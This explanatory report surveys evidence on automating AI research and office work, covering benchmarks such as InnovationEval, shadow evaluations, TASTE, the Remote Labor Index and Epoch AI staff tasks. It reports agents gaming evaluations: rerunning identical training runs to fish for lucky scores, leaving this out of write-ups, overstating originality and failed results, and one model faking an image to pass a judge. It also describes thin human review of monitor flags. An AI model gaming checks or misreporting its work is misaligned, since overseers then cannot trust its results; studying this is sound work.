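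This comparison favours the agents. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed and could not revise it, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts and so is partly due to luck. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore read the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine.

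Their other comparison is fairer. They started each of 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so the agents apparently didn't need a person to suggest where to start. But they did need earlier human research. Almost all of the agents' methods for sycophancy (98%) followed the same published approach.

The check on general abilities was also lenient. It could miss a drop of about 11 points on a benchmark, and all ten reported methods made the models somewhat worse at following precise instructions.

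In the experiment most like self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after its full training process. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet could choose only the data, not the training method, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten behaviours Sonnet was trying to improve.

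In a case reported by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol needed only a brief prompt to find training settings, select chips and run the script that post-trained the smaller Luna model (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*). An OpenAI employee later qualified how much of this Sol had devised itself, which matters because running a training process, though useful, is a smaller achievement than inventing one.

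### Open-ended research

A task can be scored only after someone has decided what to measure. To test the rest of the research process, researchers have asked AI systems to produce complete papers or new methods.

An early example was the AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. This result was an important step, but weak evidence of research ability. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that when the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Rerunning the review would have rejected about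 half of the accepted papers. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a company can submit many and publicise only the successes.

#### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test that avoids some of these problems. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a further budget for experiments.

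They did this for two papers, and both times the agent completed all the engineering without human help. But the human authors gave the results overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had more trouble testing ideas and reporting the results than coming up with ideas. They proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, and one of the two papers got 3 out of 4 for originality, the highest mark either received on any aspect. But the agents tested their ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped the ideas when these tests failed. They then presented the weak negative results as substantial findings.

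The agents also managed their time badly. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. These reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have changed the experiments.

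Two papers are a small sample, and authors who know that an AI system wrote a paper may judge it harshly or prefer their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problems weren't limited to one model.

#### InnovationEval

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment with a more objective measure of success. They asked agents to invent a training technique and compared its benefit with that of a human invention the models had never seen. The human technique comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program learns only that the attempt failed. The human technique also uses feedback such as the error message, so the model learns more from each attempt.

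Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on a GPU, the type of chip used to train AI models, and no internet access. Fable's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, but made training much slower. Sol apparently reused methods it had already learned. Comparing scores after similar training times and excluding gains from other sources reduced the figure to 15%.

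Knowing the human paper's technique was not enough for the models to match its result. The newer GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in its training data, got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the technique. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement it but gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 fell short even when given the text of the paper.

Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, is still a bottleneck. This is consistent with the agents' success at engineering in the shadow evaluations, because code can run without the method working. When an experiment fails, a researcher also needs judgment to decide whether the idea or the implementation is wrong.

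InnovationEval sets a high standard because the human technique is a published success, and nobody knows how many other researchers tried and failed to find something as good. Most people would probably also fail to match one particular successful paper with 3,000 GPU-hours. The result therefore shows that these models can't reliably produce a good new method on demand, but not that they are worse at this than a typical researcher. Both experiments predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast and expect to repeat the test.

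### Judging which ideas are worth pursuing

Anthropic has tested research judgment more directly, using real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and had them propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice. It favored the model's proposal in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026.

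These were moments when the person had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the person's next step was already strong, models did better only about 20% of the time. At these rates, a model would choose better than the person more than half the time only if people chose badly in over two-thirds of all decisions. The test is therefore good evidence that models' judgment is improving, but not that it has overtaken that of Anthropic's researchers.

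*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a larger decision, choosing between research proposals. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals that Claude had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers' preference was clear. Other researchers would agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and most other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

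Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models that scored near chance, although both do very well on tests of agents. Judging proposals may therefore be less tied to general capability than most benchmarks are. But each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the scores can't reliably rank the models. Fable also did much better, at 69%, on pairs addressing different research questions. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

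Researchers also find judging proposals hard, and their agreement with one another was only about 53% before the discussions. If experts can't agree on which proposals are good, it is difficult to train a model to recognise them, or to know when it has surpassed the experts. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, not whether the preferred project would have succeeded.

Anthropic argues, as Redwood Research's essay does, that most progress in AI is incremental, so research could speed up a great deal even if people still had to set its direction. Anthropic also suggests that AI could get better at judgment, as it has at other things, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

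### Whether the results can be trusted

In InnovationEval, both agents described their results misleadingly. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out, and both agents presented their methods as more original than they were.

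The automated alignment researchers also sometimes reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of the 39 were reruns of this kind. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The agents had to describe each method before seeing its score, another AI system compared the description with the code, and a separate program did the scoring. Such precautions work well when the goal is a number, but they would be less useful for a paper whose main claim is an interpretation of the evidence.

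Similar problems affect attempts to measure the models. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated some of the model's behaviour. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the published evaluation.

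If people have to check everything an agent reports, they lose some of the time it saves. Companies already leave much of the checking to AI. *Handoff* calculates from Anthropic's figures that automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, not bad science, but people trying to check every research result would face the same problem of volume. Human approval may not be much of a safeguard either. In one trial that *Handoff* cites, people whose AI agent was secretly promoting an option chose it 86% of the time.

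## How far other work has been automated

By early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good as experienced professionals on one set of office tasks, but it failed 97.5% of the freelance projects in another test. Both tests use paid work, but the first consists of well-defined tasks and the second of complete projects.

### Professional tasks and complete projects

The office tasks come from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 US occupations. Hundreds of experts helped make the tasks realistic, and judges compare each model's work with an expert's. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matches the experts on these tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 probably outperforms them, but that AI's effects on the economy were still limited.

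The freelance projects belong to the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from freelancers on the Upwork marketplace and range from data analysis to architectural plans and animated advertisements. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects for which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

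*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported an automation rate of 2.5% for the best agent. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports higher rates for models from 2026, with 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Better models explain only part of the increase. The newer agents also had a larger budget for each project, and a second agent criticised their drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. With this number of projects, chance alone makes a rate of 15.8% uncertain by nearly 5 points either way.

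At that rate, an agent isn't necessarily cheaper than a freelancer. If Fable 5 spent its full budget of $150 on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with an average professional fee of $633. Someone would also have to check which results were acceptable.

The low rates partly reflect the choice of projects, many of which involve 3D models, video or graphic design. In the original tests, agents succeeded mostly at audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Evaluators judged 46% of the failed projects amateurish and found missing or incomplete work in 36%. GPT-5, which scored 57 out of 100 on the measure of human abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, completed 1.7% of the projects to a professional standard.

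### What self-contained tasks leave out

Epoch AI reviewed several benchmarks of "economic value" in February 2026. According to the summary in its *Publications*, Epoch AI expects progress on these benchmarks to go along with economic usefulness, but says their tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

A self-contained task comes with instructions, the necessary files and a clear end point. In most jobs, somebody has to produce those first. An accountant may spend a morning finding out why two departments report different figures and ten minutes correcting the spreadsheet, but only the correction would make a good benchmark question. If an employer could hand over 16 hours of a 40-hour week in this form, a model could score 100% on a benchmark of such tasks while covering 40% of the job.

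Even the Remote Labor Index, with its much larger projects, leaves out a good deal of remote work. It excludes work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring or customer service, and work that takes a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results. An agent could therefore score 100% and still be unable to run a freelance business.

The Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho looked for such gaps by giving AI systems three tasks from Ho's own work in early 2026:

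- Claude Code built a working web interface for an economic model, but many of the results it displayed were wrong.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a readable article with so many small errors that, even after giving it about forty comments, Ho preferred to start again.
- ChatGPT Atlas had to copy a finished article from Google Docs into the newsletter platform Substack. It moved the main text but made up the footnotes.

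The copying was the most routine of the three tasks, and the agents did worst at it. Ho gave AI an even chance of managing each task by a date between late 2027 and early 2029, but expected to keep the job longer because other tasks would become the bottleneck. For instance, if AI wrote better podcast questions than the staff, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the conversation.

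AI has since become better at using a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. This reduces one obstacle to office automation, but Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

### Rising tides and crashing waves

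Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech studied a much wider range of occupations, but only with self-contained tasks. They started with the 18,786 tasks in the O\*NET survey and had GPT-4 select those where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned each selected task into scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information. They had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, respond in up to 700 words.

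People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five responses to each scenario. The researchers didn't tell them that AI had written the responses. A response counted as adequate if a manager would accept it without edits. Across 6,648 tasks, 60% of responses met that standard, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The adequate share ranged from roughly half to three-quarters, depending on the model.

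Mertens and colleagues studied whether AI takes over work in "crashing waves" or "rising tides". In a crashing wave, models quickly go from failing at a narrow group of tasks to succeeding at nearly all of them, while in a rising tide they improve gradually at almost everything. A crashing wave could put people out of work with little warning.

To tell the two apart, the researchers measured how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, using log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures). The log-odds fell by only 0.27 when a task would take a person ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues found a fall of 1.08 in METR's data, which consist mostly of software and research tasks. The table applies both slopes to an imaginary model that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks.

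| Time a person needs | Success with the MIT slope | Success with the METR slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

When a model improves, it gains most on tasks that it previously completed about half the time. If success falls steeply with task length, only tasks of a certain length are in that range, so gains come at one length after another. With the flat slope, nearly all tasks are in the middle range and improve together. Still, METR's data look less like a crashing wave than the name suggests, because success falls only from 60% to 34% over a tenfold increase in length.

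#### Task length as a measure of progress

METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half of the time, is a useful summary when longer tasks are much harder. With the flat slope, doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only about 2 percentage points, so a gain of that size doubles the time horizon. In the MIT data, the length of task that the best models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, but the same trend raises the success rate on a given task by only 8 to 10 points a year. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

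Time horizons also vary between kinds of work. Epoch AI cites a METR finding that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than METR's headline figures, which would reduce five hours to between three and eight minutes. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer. Transcribing music is quick for a professional but too hard for current agents, while they can finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

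Mertens and colleagues ruled out some explanations for the difference from METR's results. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data barely changed its slope (from −1.08 to −0.99). Errors in people's estimates of task length could flatten the MIT slope, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain all of the difference. They think a more likely explanation is that the kinds of task differ. One wrong step can make a program fail, and longer programs have more steps that depend on one another, whereas a long report may consist of sections that succeed or fail independently.

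The study's design may also have made long tasks easier. A task might take a person 20 hours because the information is scattered across files and colleagues, but the models received all of it in a short scenario. If long tasks are hard for AI mainly because they require gathering information, the study would have removed much of the difficulty. The flat slope is therefore good evidence about how well models write answers to short briefs, but weaker evidence about how well they do long jobs.

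#### What the tide implies about a general factor

A rising tide fits the "deep" and "contingent" worlds equally well if developers work on many skills at once. The tasks also have a lot in common, because in each one the model reads a short scenario and writes a short response. Models that are good at this will tend to do well whether the subject is law or catering.

Newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, but larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, with a slope of −0.32 compared with −0.23. This suggests that models improve in more than one way. A larger model and a newer one could therefore have the same average performance but do well on different tasks.

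Success rates ranged from 50% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair. These rates don't show where AI is strongest relative to people. Computing and mathematics had a lower rate (56%) than food preparation (65%), although programming is one of AI's strongest subjects. The computing tasks took people about eight times as long on average, and the overall relationship between task length and success would account for about 6 points of the 9-point gap.

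### What a general score misses

Epoch AI has tested models on larger pieces of its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project design. Each of six models had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without human help.

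Epoch AI graded AI models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

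A model can meet 82% of the requirements on average without producing any acceptable results. If a task had ten independent requirements and the model met each one 82% of the time, it would meet all ten about 14% of the time. The requirements it misses may also be the hardest. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments.

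Epoch AI also removes tasks from the test once models have mastered them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The test is therefore a good guide to what models still can't do, but it doesn't measure what share of Epoch AI's work they could take over.

#### Two models with the same index score

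GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the 17-point difference between them here must come from factors the index doesn't capture, plus chance. Chance could have a substantial effect, with only 11 tasks and one attempt at each. If the difference between the models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. Chance alone would then be unlikely to produce a 17-point gap, but the true gap could be anywhere from a few points to more than 30.

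Scores on narrower benchmarks already pointed to differences between the two model families. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on the general index (166 to 164) but lower on a version that uses only software engineering benchmarks (164 to 167). These gaps of 2 and 3 points can't be compared directly with the 17-point gap on the staff tasks, which are scored on a different scale.

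The difference doesn't mean that Claude is generally better at paid work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design, but did badly at software engineering. Because the two tests favour different models, an employer choosing between the models would do better to try both on the work in question.

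These results are compatible with Zhu's finding that one index explains 77% of the variance in four work benchmarks. Zhu's sample included both weak and strong models, which a general score separates well. In Epoch AI's October test, too, the open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with well-defined tasks. The index is much less useful for choosing between two leading models, or for deciding whether either is good enough to work alone.

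### Physical work

Most of these tests leave out physical work. For example, the MIT study's high success rate for installation, maintenance and repair covers only written work, such as explaining a fault, not the repair itself. GPT-4 classified about 63% of all O\*NET tasks as ones on which language models could save at least 10% of the time. The remaining 37% include most of the predominantly physical tasks, though robots could still take over some of these. Both percentages are shares of tasks, not of working hours or jobs.

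Measuring how far physical work has been automated requires tests of robots. A language model may be able to explain how to replace a boiler valve, but a robot doing the job would also need to reach the valve, grip it and detect whether it was stuck. In February 2026, Epoch AI assessed what robots could do autonomously in industrial settings, household tasks and navigation.

### Changes in employment

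Employers' use of AI does not depend only on what it can do. Mertens and colleagues note that companies may find it costly to give a model the information it needs, and that regulations may bar some uses. But a company might replace staff with a system that does the job worse, if it is cheap enough.

AI appears to have had only a small effect on the economy as a whole so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the economy, and as of May, seven showed no evidence that it is. The same research found that employment trends in an occupation correlate with the use of AI to automate work, but not with its use to assist workers. This is consistent with AI's effect depending on how people use it as well as how capable it is, although the correlation could have other causes.

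In an S&P Global survey of employers, the share of companies that had cut staff because of AI over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share that had added staff. The expected difference for 2026 was 2 points. These figures count companies, not jobs, so they don't measure the change in employment. Larger companies were more likely to expect a reduction, while small and medium-sized ones still expected AI to increase their staff.

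### Which weaknesses AI research shares

Some of the weaknesses in these tests would also hold back AI research, while others matter mainly in different jobs.

| Weakness | Where it appeared | Importance for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Designing informative experiments | Epoch AI's staff tasks | High, and greater than in most jobs |
| Interpreting results and finding the main point | Epoch AI's staff tasks | High |
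| Noticing faults in one's own work | Epoch AI's staff tasks, Remote Labor Index | High |
| Learning an organisation's standards from examples | Epoch AI's staff tasks | Moderate |
| Using software with a mouse | Article copying, Remote Labor Index | Low where typed commands will do |
| Graphic design, animation and 3D modelling | Remote Labor Index | Low |
| Dealing with clients, physical work | Mostly left out of the tests | Low, unless research includes making chips |

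The clearest overlap is in handling experiments. In one of Epoch AI's pilot experiments, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A mistake like this could send a whole AI research project in the wrong direction. The agents in InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye describe, also had trouble getting from an idea to a sound result. Better judgment about experiments would therefore help AI research more directly than bookkeeping or translation.

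AI still falls short of professionals at some visual work. The Center for AI Safety describes a client who wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional. AI could stay at that level for years without delaying research on language models, though it would remain a poor substitute for a jewellery designer.

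AI systems' weakness at checking their own work affects design work more than AI research. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on older AI models. For GPT-5.5, the judge gave an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate human evaluators found. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a badly made 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. In AI research, a program can often score the result instead. That advantage disappears when the result is an explanation or a choice of what to study next, because checking it is then much the same problem as checking a design.
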